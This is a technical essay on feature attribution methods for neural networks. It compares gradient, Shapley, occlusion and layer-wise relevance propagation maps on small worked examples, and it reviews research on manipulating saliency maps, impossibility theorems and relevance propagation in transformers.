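The map shows how the score responds, on average, to small changes in pictures near this one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average for the two-pixel network settles at about (3.8, −0.8). In about 8% of the noisy copies, the second pixel is brighter than the first, which switches off $h_1$ and changes the gradient to (1, 2).

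Integrated gradients compares the picture with a reference input $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of anything to see. It follows a straight line from the reference to the picture and adds up the slopes on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

The values sum to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, so each one is meant to show how much its pixel contributed to the change in score between the reference and the picture. With a reference of zero, both hidden neurons stay active along the whole line, so the gradient is constant and the map is again (8, −1).

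The user has to choose the reference. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows photographs for which different references give visibly different maps. The same happens with two pixels. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 2 (white), a black reference gives (8, −1), a mid-grey one gives (4, 0) and a white one gives (0, 1). The first pixel is white, so it gets no credit with the white reference. The second pixel counts against the class with the black reference, neither for nor against it with the mid-grey one, and for it with the white one.

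DeepLIFT also uses a reference but needs no integral. It runs the reference and the picture through the network, and then propagates the difference in score backwards. In its simplest form, the rule for passing a contribution $C_j$ from neuron *j* to its input *i* is

$$C_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x}_i)}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}(x_{i'} - \bar{x}_{i'})}\, C_j$$

DeepLIFT's rule is LRP-0 with differences from a reference in place of activations. Biases cancel in the subtraction, so they receive no share of the score. The rule traces how each pixel's difference from the reference passed through the network to the score. In a network without biases, a zero reference makes the rule identical to LRP-0, and the two-pixel map is (8, −1). With a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, DeepLIFT always agrees with integrated gradients, but in deeper networks the two can differ.

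Guided backpropagation changes the gradient computation itself. Let $G_j$ be the signal that arrives at ReLU neuron *j* from above. Ordinary backpropagation passes it on if the neuron was active. The guided version also requires the signal to be positive:

$$G_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\, \max(0, G_j)$$

In the two-pixel network, the signals that reach the hidden neurons are 3 and 1, both positive, so guided backpropagation discards nothing and its map equals the gradient, (4, −1). If the weight of $h_1$ in the score were −3, the gradient would be (−2, 5), but guided backpropagation would give (1, 2) because it would ignore $h_1$. It is harder to say what this map shows, but roughly, it shows which pixels would strengthen the neurons that support the class, leaving out the neurons that oppose it.

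### Why Grad-CAM's maps look different

In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces several grids of activations, or channels, each of which responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM gives channel *k* a weight equal to its average gradient over all *Z* positions, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}} \qquad\qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

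Here $A^k_{uv}$ is the activation of channel *k* at position (*u*, *v*). Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid *M* to the size of the picture, which gives a blurry map of where the network found patterns that raise the class score. The two-pixel network has no such grid, so Grad-CAM can't produce a map for it.

Grad-CAM's blobs look much clearer than the speckled output of gradient times input, but the comparison is uneven because Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) applied the methods at the same layers and scored each map by how much of its positive attribution fell on the correct photograph in a grid of four. Gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, but both did poorly at the pixels.

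Some of the remaining difference comes from how coarse the maps are. Rao and colleagues blurred integrated-gradients maps made at the input pixels of VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, and compared their scores with Grad-CAM's, image by image. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.3 without blurring and 0.78 with it. This suggests that two maps can look different mainly because one is coarser, though similar scores don't prove that the maps agree in detail. Blurring worked less well for gradient-times-input maps in networks with batch normalization, which re-centres and rescales activations.

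### Methods that remove pixels

Occlusion replaces a pixel by its reference value and records how far the score falls:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with pixel } i \text{ set to } \bar{x}_i)$$

Occlusion measures how far the score falls when one pixel alone is removed. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score from 7 to 2, and setting only the second to zero raises it from 7 to 8, so the map is (5, −1). A single pixel rarely matters in a photograph, so users cover patches instead. Rao and colleagues, for example, slid a 16-by-16-pixel square across the picture in steps of 8 pixels.

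Removing one pixel at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. If either of two traffic lights would be enough for the class, covering one of them changes nothing, and both get a value near zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the pixels in the set *S* have their actual values and all others have their reference values. For a picture with *d* pixels, the Shapley value is

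$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of pixel *i* is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the pixels could appear. Two pixels can appear in two orders. The first pixel adds 8 if it comes first and 7 − 2 = 5 if it comes second, for an average of 6.5. The second pixel adds 2 if it comes first and 7 − 8 = −1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. The map (6.5, 0.5) sums to 7, which is the difference between the picture's score and the reference's. Shapley values always sum to this difference.

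The exact calculation is infeasible for real pictures, since even a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 2<sup>784</sup> combinations of pixels. A group of methods called SHAP estimates the values instead, usually by sampling combinations or treating whole patches as single features.

### One network, many maps

Each map below describes the same score for the same picture. Methods that need a reference use zero, except the bounded-pixel rule, which uses the limits of the pixel range.

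| Method | What the numbers describe | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score at this picture | (4, −1) | 3 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | Average slope near this picture | (3.8, −0.8) | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | Slope through supporting neurons only | (4, −1) | 3 |
| Gradient times input | Slope extended down to zero | (8, −1) | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | Change along a straight line from black | (8, −1) | 7 |
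| DeepLIFT | Differences from black, passed through the network | (8, −1) | 7 |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing one pixel | (5, −1) | 4 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding a pixel | (6.5, 0.5) | 7 |
| LRP-0 | Score divided by signed contributions | (8, −1) | 7 |
| LRP gamma, γ = 1 | The same, with positive weights doubled | (6, 1) | 7 |
| LRP z-plus | Score divided by positive contributions only | (5, 2) | 7 |
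| LRP bounded pixels, range 0 to 2 | Score divided by distance from the least favourable value | (4, 3) | 7 |

The rows differ partly because the first three list slopes and the others list amounts of score. The amounts also differ among themselves, because in this network the two pixels' effects on the score don't simply add. Starting from black, the first pixel alone produces a score of 8 and the second alone produces 2, but together they produce 7, which is 3 less than the sum of 10. The loss occurs in $h_1$, where the second pixel cancels half of the first pixel's signal, which it can do only if the first pixel is lit.

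Most of the rows differ in how they subtract this loss of 3 from the two pixels. LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT subtract all of it from the second pixel, which gives (8, 2 − 3). Z-plus subtracts all of it from the first, which gives (8 − 3, 2). Shapley values split it equally, and the gamma rule subtracts 2 from the first pixel and 1 from the second. Occlusion subtracts the full 3 from both, so its values add up to only 4.

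The loss belongs to the pair. A complete description of the network would list three values: 8 for the first pixel alone, 2 for the second alone, and a loss of 3 when both are present. A map with one number per pixel has no place for the loss, so every method needs a convention for dividing it between the two pixels. An equal split is attractive because it is even-handed, but that even-handedness comes from the convention rather than the network. A real classifier has interactions among thousands of pixels, so the convention determines far more of the map.

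### The same function from different networks

Some disagreements are harder to explain as differences in convention. Suppose two pixels, *a* and *b*, are never negative. One network outputs $y = a$. Another computes $h = a + b$ and then outputs $y = h - b$. The two networks give the same output for every picture, and *b* never affects it.

When $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, both networks output 1. Z-plus gives the map (1, 0) for the first network. In the second, the output neuron receives 4 from *h* and −3 from *b*. Z-plus ignores the negative contribution and passes all the relevance to *h*, which divides it in the ratio 1 to 3. The resulting map is (0.25, 0.75), so pixel *b* gets most of the relevance even though it has no influence on the output. If *b* were 99, it would get 99% of the relevance. LRP-0 gives the map (1, 0) for both networks. In the second, it assigns a relevance of 4 to *h* and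 −3 directly to *b*. When *h* then passes 1 to *a* and 3 to *b*, the amounts at *b* cancel.

Implementation invariance requires that networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal maps. Kindermans and colleagues credit Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, with formalizing this requirement. Occlusion, Shapley values, the gradient and integrated gradients meet it because they depend only on the function the network computes. LRP-0 meets it in ReLU networks because it equals gradient times input there. Methods whose maps also depend on how they treat the network's internal signals, such as z-plus, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, can violate it.

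Rao and colleagues built a case of this kind in VGG19. They placed four photographs in a grid and gave each its own final classifier, connected to none of the other three, so they could not affect its score. Then they inserted an extra layer before the classifier. Most of its neurons reproduce the original computation. Two new neurons sum the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, and the next layer adds these sums so that they cancel, leaving the score exactly the same. But z-plus passes relevance back only through the positive neuron, so nearly all the relevance moves to photographs that cannot influence the score.

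Nobody would train a classifier like this by accident, and merging the inserted layer with the one above it would undo the trick, since both are linear. But a milder form of the problem arises in ordinary use. As Rao and colleagues explain, a user of LRP can convert a batch-normalization layer into a small convolution or merge it with a neighbouring layer. The classifier's outputs are the same either way, but relevance may be distributed differently. The software may make this choice without the user knowing.

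A viewer who sees that z-plus puts 0.75 on *b* will conclude that the output depends on *b*, which is false of both small networks. A defender of z-plus could say that the networks work differently, since one of them adds *b* and then subtracts it, and that an explanation of the process should reflect this. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness does refer to the process, but a full account of it would include the subtraction, which z-plus leaves out.

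### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues tested a related requirement in 2017. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for the same digits with every pixel value lowered by 1. It had the same weights, and new first-layer biases that exactly compensated for the shift *m*:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b - \sum_i w_i m_i$$

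Both networks therefore gave the same output for corresponding pictures and had the same accuracy, 98.3%. The gradient and guided backpropagation also produced the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP with a root point of zero, and integrated gradients with a zero reference produced different maps for the two. SmoothGrad's maps were the same for both networks if the method it averaged gave the same maps, and different if that method's maps differed.

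The two-pixel network shows why. Lowering both values by 1 turns the picture into (1, 0), and the compensating bias of $h_2$ is 3. The score is still 7 and the gradient is still (4, −1), but LRP-0 now gives (4, 0) and sends the other 3 units to the bias. This matches the integrated gradients result for the mid-grey reference, because a value of zero means mid-grey in the shifted encoding. The maps changed because the shift changed the meaning of "absent" from black to grey.

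A user can prevent this failure by defining the reference as a black image instead of the number zero. In the experiment, integrated gradients with a black reference gave the same map for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues then tried shifts that differed from pixel to pixel. To make gradient times input produce any desired map $\hat{s}$, they solved for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

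They chose a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The second network's biases cancelled the cat, so the prediction did not change, but the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected.

This result is weaker than it looks. The shifted pictures contained the cat, and shifting the reference by the same amount would have restored the original map from integrated gradients. The mistake was to assume that a uniform image is a neutral input for a network whose biases are set for pictures containing a cat. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that a person would notice the trick in the picture, but point out that nobody could make such a check by eye for sound or text.

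### Rewriting the map without changing the output

In 2019, the network itself no longer had to be altered. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the classifier as it was and made changes to the picture that people can hardly see. They took one picture *x*, chose the relevance map $h^t$ of another as a target, and searched for a picture $x'$ that minimised

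$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \lambda\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where *h* is the map, *g* is the list of the network's outputs for all classes, and λ balances the two aims. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were.

The search follows gradients of the map, which are mostly zero in a ReLU network because the network is made of flat pieces. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU by a rounded version, the softplus, during the search:

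$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log(1 + e^{\beta t})$$

A large β makes the softplus almost identical to the ReLU. They then tested the finished pictures on the original network.

They manipulated 100 ImageNet pictures for each of six methods, using a pretrained VGG-16. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and LRP, with z-plus in the upper layers and the bounded-pixel rule at the input. The maps from all six could be manipulated. A picture of a dog was given the map of a cat, and another picture's map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The predicted class never changed, and the outputs moved by a median of about a thousandth. Results were comparable on three other network designs. Z-plus was supposed to be steadier than the gradient, and PatternAttribution had been reliable under every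 shift that Kindermans and colleagues tried, but a deliberate search still found changes to the pictures that altered the maps from both.

The explanation that Dombrowski and colleagues offer is geometric. All pictures with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at any picture points at right angles to it. On a nearly flat surface, a short walk barely changes that direction. If the surface bends sharply, a few steps can turn the gradient around while the score remains the same. For a network with softplus neurons and a gradient rescaled to length 1, they prove that

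$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d(p, p_0)$ is the distance between two pictures measured along the surface, and *C* depends on the weights. The surface of a ReLU network has creases, where the curvature is infinite. In the two-pixel network, the crease runs along the line where the pixels are equal:

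| Picture | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.99) | 6.01 | (4, −1) | (8, −1.99) |
| (2, 2.01) | 6.02 | (1, 2) | (2, 4.02) |

These pictures look identical and their scores are almost equal, but the second pixel changes from evidence against the class to the main evidence for it.

The proposed remedy is to smooth out the creases. The original network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus neurons and β around 1 produces the map. For both pictures in the table, the copy's gradient is about (2.5, 0.5). In the experiments, lowering β restored the original map of a manipulated picture, for LRP as well as the gradient. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that it is closely related to softplus smoothing in a one-layer network. The softplus method needs one pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker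 who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but with much less success.

Smoothing makes the map describe a slightly different classifier from the one that made the decision, a mismatch that the robustness results do not measure. The map (2.5, 0.5) is close to the average of the gradients on either side of the crease, but it is not the gradient at either picture. Training the classifier with softplus neurons from the start would remove the mismatch, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

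What the attack proves about the gradient is also debatable. The manipulated gradient map is the correct gradient of the manipulated picture, so it is a correct answer to the question about tiny changes. But the attack does refute the looser reading that a map shows the evidence in the picture. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a doctor who relies on such a map for a clinical decision. Like the two dog pictures, two images could look the same to the doctor and receive the same diagnosis but have different explanations.

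### The impossibility theorems

A better method might avoid these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) covers a broad class of methods at once. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who has only the attribution and wants to infer how the model behaves near a given input, for instance whether raising one feature would raise or lower the output.

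The central theorem has three assumptions:

- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference, or its average if there are several references.
- *Linearity.* Roughly, if the model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- *A rich class of models.* The model could be any of a large set of functions, including ones that bend several times near the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

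Under these assumptions, no rule for turning the attribution into an answer is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose the user calls a feature "rising" whenever its attribution is positive. This rule has two accuracy rates, one for models whose output rises with the feature and one for models whose output does not. Tossing a coin gives two rates that add up to one. The theorem is that, in the worst case, the two rates of any rule based on the attribution add up to at most one.

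Suppose a picture has a single pixel with value 2, and the reference value is 0. One model's score rises steadily from 0 to 8 as the pixel goes from 0 to 2. Another's rises from 0 to 10 when the pixel reaches 1.5, then falls back to 8. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the pixel +8 in both cases, because with one pixel they depend only on the scores at the two end points. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. The gradient is +4 for the first and −4 for the second, so it gives the right answer for small enough changes. The gradient is not complete, and the theorem does not apply to it.

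The paper gives integrated gradients and SHAP as examples of methods that the theorem covers. LRP does not fit the theorem neatly. Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution method as something that depends only on the model's function, the reference and the input, but z-plus also depends on how the network implements the function, as the example with *a* and *b* showed. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 depends only on the function, but it is not complete when biases take a share of the relevance.

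That exception is narrow, however. In the one-pixel example, LRP-0 gives +8 for the first model and −8 for the second, where the biases absorb the remaining 16. The results differ only because LRP-0 doesn't conserve relevance at the pixels. Any rule that conserves relevance exactly, including z-plus when no bias takes a share, must give the single pixel the whole score of 8 in both models. The conservation that Bach and colleagues required in 2015 therefore gives the two models the same map, whether or not the theorem applies.

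The theorem concerns the worst case. If the model is known to be linear, the sign of a feature's attribution, together with the direction in which the feature departs from the reference, shows whether the output rises or falls. A trained image classifier may be better behaved than the worst function in its class, and the theorem does not establish how often a particular map misleads. But a user who wants a guarantee has to show that the classifier is well behaved, and completeness does not help with that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first, then testing it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, such as images with the snow changed to find out whether a wolf classifier depends on it.

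A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), instead concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about some of the models or leave the features unranked. The proof is four lines long, and the preprint's software checks it formally. The result is not about pixel maps, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so it is a reason not to treat a map of one network as a fact about wolves, or about every network trained on the same photographs. It does not count against the map as a description of that one network.

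### Different questions

The natural defence of attribution methods is that their maps disagree because they measure different things. This explains much of the evidence. The gradient of −1 and the Shapley value of 0.5 for the second pixel are both correct, since the gradient measures the effect of a slight change and the Shapley value measures the effect of adding the pixel to a darker picture. The uniform shift changed what was being measured by changing what zero meant. Even the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can be read this way, as a proof that one cannot infer the effect of a small change from an account of how the score built up from a reference.

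But if this defence is right, the question "Which pixels mattered?" has no answer until somebody specifies the change, the reference and the layer. The expert of 2015 would need to know all three before judging any decision from the colours. Claims that one method is more faithful than another are also incomplete without these details, because a test that removes pixels favours methods that measure the effect of removal.

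The defence that every map is legitimate for some question has limits. When z-plus assigns 0.75 to a pixel that cannot affect the output, the map shows only where positive signals travelled in one particular wiring of the network. That might be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the snow. The defence also works only for people who choose their question before they see the maps. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes the first map can try other methods, rules and references until the relevance lands on the wolf.

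## Does relevance propagation still work on transformers?

The 2015 LRP rules divide relevance within weighted sums and assume that the weights are the same for every picture. Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers, also compute sums whose weights depend on the input. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. An operation called attention updates each token with information from other tokens.

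Attention computes three shorter lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a match score. The softmax turns each token's match scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. If *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and each key has *d* numbers, then

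$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z) \qquad\qquad O = AV$$

The original rules don't cover the two products of activations, the softmax between them, or layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each token's activations to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks, does not preserve total relevance in transformers. For a product $y = ab$, it gives *ab* to each factor, so the total doubles. Across layer normalization, its values add up to nearly zero, because doubling all of a token's activations barely changes the layer's output.

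### Dividing a product

Suppose *y* = *ab*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so *y* = 6. Setting either factor to zero removes all 6, so each alone accounts for the whole output. But under conservation the two relevance scores must sum to 6, so they can't both be 6. One could give 3 to each, as Shapley values do with a reference of zero, or hold *a* constant and give all 6 to *b*, and there is no basis in the function itself for preferring either division.

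In 2022, Ali and colleagues used a version of LRP known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, so that *O* = *AV* becomes an ordinary weighted sum and all the relevance goes to the values. This conserves relevance and avoids the softmax, but queries and keys receive nothing. If the word "who" in a question serves only to direct a model's attention to a name, CP-LRP assigns that role no relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also skipped the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention operations, so some older "LRP" results for transformers come from rules applied to only part of the network.

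Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that send relevance through the attention weights as well. They approximate each operation by a first-order Taylor expansion, as in deep Taylor decomposition. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, the backward pass through attention has three steps:

1. *Weights and values.* Each product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output $O_{jp}$. Half goes to the weight and half to the value.
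2. *Softmax.* The relevance of the weights passes to the match scores by the formula below.
3. *Queries and keys.* Each match score's relevance is again split in half, between the query and the key.

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big)$$

Layer normalization has the simplest rule, which passes relevance through unchanged. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, justify this rule by arguing that the layer mainly changes the scale of activations. The whole procedure still needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and computes it as gradient times input, with altered slopes at the attention and normalization layers.

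A small example shows what the steps do. A token attends to two patches with match scores of 2.1 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The patches' values are the single numbers 8 and 4, so the token receives 6 + 1 = 7. Let its relevance also be 7. In the first step, the values get 3 and 0.5, and the weights get the same. In the second, the match scores get 2.1 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5) = 0.79 and 1 × (0.5 − 0.25 × 3.5) = −0.38. The second is negative because attention to the second patch takes weight away from the first, whose value is higher. After the third step, the totals are as follows, with the effect of removing each patch for comparison:

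| Method | First patch | Second patch | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| AttnLRP | 3.39 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 3.91 |
| Removing one patch | 3 | −1 | – | 2 |

Without the second patch, all the attention would go to the first and the output would rise to 8. AttnLRP captures part of this effect and CP-LRP captures none of it, but both still assign the second patch positive relevance.

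AttnLRP also loses 3.09 of the 7 units of relevance at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the constant part of a Taylor expansion absorbs relevance and that this technically violates conservation. Raising both match scores by 1 doesn't change the weights or the output, but under the softmax rule it changes the match scores' relevance from 0.79 and −0.38 to 1.16 and −0.75.

### The scores behind AttnLRP

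Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than other methods, "by a large margin", on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. A later comparison by Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, points the same way for vision. They ran a removal test on a vision transformer with 1,000 pictures, blurring four patches at a time. One run started with the most relevant patches and another with the least relevant. The result is the area between the two curves of the class score, and a larger area is better:

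| Method | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.46 |
| Lee and Millan Arias's version of LRP | 1.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 |
| Gradient-based estimate of Shapley values | 0.07 |
| Gradient times input | −0.003 |
| Random order | −0.02 |

The gap between LRP and the gradient methods is very large. But Lee and Millan Arias configured their version of LRP to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention operation. This version tied with AttnLRP, so the results don't support the softmax rule in particular.

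According to Lee and Millan Arias, Achtibat and colleagues tested language models on questions whose answers are passages of a given text, and found that the most relevant token lay inside the answer in 94% of cases. In Lee and Millan Arias's own test on about 5,800 questions, the most relevant token lay inside the answer the model had chosen in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a procedure that only highlighted the model's answer would score 100% without showing which words of the question or the text had led to it.

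### Leave-one-out as the standard

Another way to judge the rules is to compare them with leave-one-out, which occludes one feature at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as its standard because it depends only on the function a network computes. The paper traces LRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the way LRP divides relevance between the factors of a product and to its softmax rule.

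Their argument about products uses the function $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so *y* = 24. A network can multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, or $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. AttnLRP halves the relevance at each multiplication, which gives (6, 6, 12) in the first case and (12, 6, 6) in the second, so it violates implementation invariance, as z-plus does. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input in both cases.

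To test this on a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention, so that (*QK*<sup>⊤</sup>)*V* and *Q*(*K*<sup>⊤</sup>*V*) give identical results. They trained the network on handwritten digits, to an accuracy of about 85%, and computed AttnLRP maps for both orders. The maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for the two orders but did worse against leave-one-out, with a correlation of −0.37. The experiment does not carry over directly to standard transformers, where the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order.

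In their second argument, You and colleagues give two reasons to distrust LRP's rule for the softmax. First, when all match scores are equal, the attention weights are equal too, and LRP may spread relevance evenly over tokens that contribute almost nothing. Second, when match scores are large but similar, the weights look nearly equal and the local slopes are uninformative, although removing a token could change the output greatly.

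They tested the idea on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, which they trained further to classify sentences (the SST collection) and longer film reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. CP-LRP served as the comparison because it bypasses the softmax. The table also includes a removal test, again the difference between deleting the least and the most relevant tokens first:

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal test | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal test |
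|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP. Most of the improvement came from treating the attention weights as constants in the middle and later layers. On the longer reviews, the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally well, perhaps because longer texts contain more correlated features, as You and colleagues suggest.

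The results do not show that the softmax alone causes the gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, because CP-LRP not only skips the softmax but also stops giving half the relevance to the attention weights. You et al. acknowledge that the gap reflects both changes. An experiment that kept the half-and-half split and changed only the softmax rule would be more informative.

Ranking tokens by leave-one-out (the last row of the table) gives a worse result on the removal test than either version of LRP, and on IMDB it gets less than half their score. A plausible reason is that leave-one-out, like any occlusion of single features, misses evidence that occurs twice, such as "wonderful" and "superb" in the same review. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore not enough to show that a map is unfaithful. The removal test also doesn't show which version of LRP is better, because AttnLRP scores higher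 on one collection and CP-LRP on the other.

### Rules for every operation

Most LRP software attaches rules to whole building blocks, such as attention layers, so a new design needs new code. The AttnLRP library, for example, uses an adapted copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias's method, DynamicLRP, instead defines rules for 47 elementary operations, including addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients.

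This graph does not store everything LRP needs. PyTorch does not keep the terms of a sum, because the slope of the sum with respect to each term is always 1, but LRP needs their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP puts a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it can reconstruct the missing values. It then divides the relevance.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for images, text, audio and combinations of these. DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of their 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. The other 25 belonged to two minor types of operation. This coverage makes it easier to apply LRP to a new model. It isn't evidence that the resulting maps are faithful, because a rule that divided relevance equally among each operation's inputs would cover every operation and still give no information about the model.

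For example, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their absolute size. Bach and colleagues considered this division unrealistic for many problems, because it counts a term that lowered the sum as supporting that sum. Transformers add each block's output to its input, so such sums occur throughout the network.

Lee and Millan Arias tested map quality on only four of the 15 models. On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP had the largest area between the removal curves, at 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. DynamicLRP's advantage came from identifying pixels that could be removed with little effect on the score, while SmoothGrad was best at finding the pixels whose removal lowered it.

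### Relevance inside the network

LRP can also stop before it reaches the input and assign relevance to internal components. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank attention heads, the parallel copies of attention within a layer. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find individual neurons that influenced a language model's next word. In their illustration, switching off one neuron removes the word "Arctic" from the output, and activating others produces "Desert" or "Candy Store" instead.

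Relevance patching (RelP), which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites as a method for "faithful and efficient circuit discovery in language models", extends this use. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some task. Activation patching finds circuits directly by replacing a component's activation with its value on another input, running the model again and measuring the change in output. This takes a separate run for each component, so estimating the changes from one backward pass could save a great deal of computation. How faithful RelP is depends on how closely its estimates match the measured changes. This check is more direct than most pixel maps allow, because the model itself produced the replacement activation.

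### Two uses from 2026

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied LRP to transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They first ran a removal test to choose a propagation rule for each of three models, and the better rule varied by model. AttnLRP did better than the constant-weights rule on two models (1.28 against 1.20, and 5.14 against 4.95) and worse on the third (0.95 against 1.09).

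The main score measured how high a map ranked the "marker genes" that biologists associate with each cell type. The maps scored much better than chance and better than ranking genes by activity. In the task with 22 finer types of blood cell, the maps also agreed more closely with the marker lists when the prediction was correct. Because the score measures agreement with biological knowledge, it supports plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

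A second experiment shows how easily such agreement can mislead. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which genes regulate which, and trained a model to predict the effect of altering one gene. They then tested the relevance maps as if a researcher knew only a few of the true links. The maps recovered these links better than random guesses. However, they agreed equally well with false networks in which every gene kept its number of links but had different partners. The maps identified genes that responded strongly, but did not distinguish the direct targets of the altered gene.

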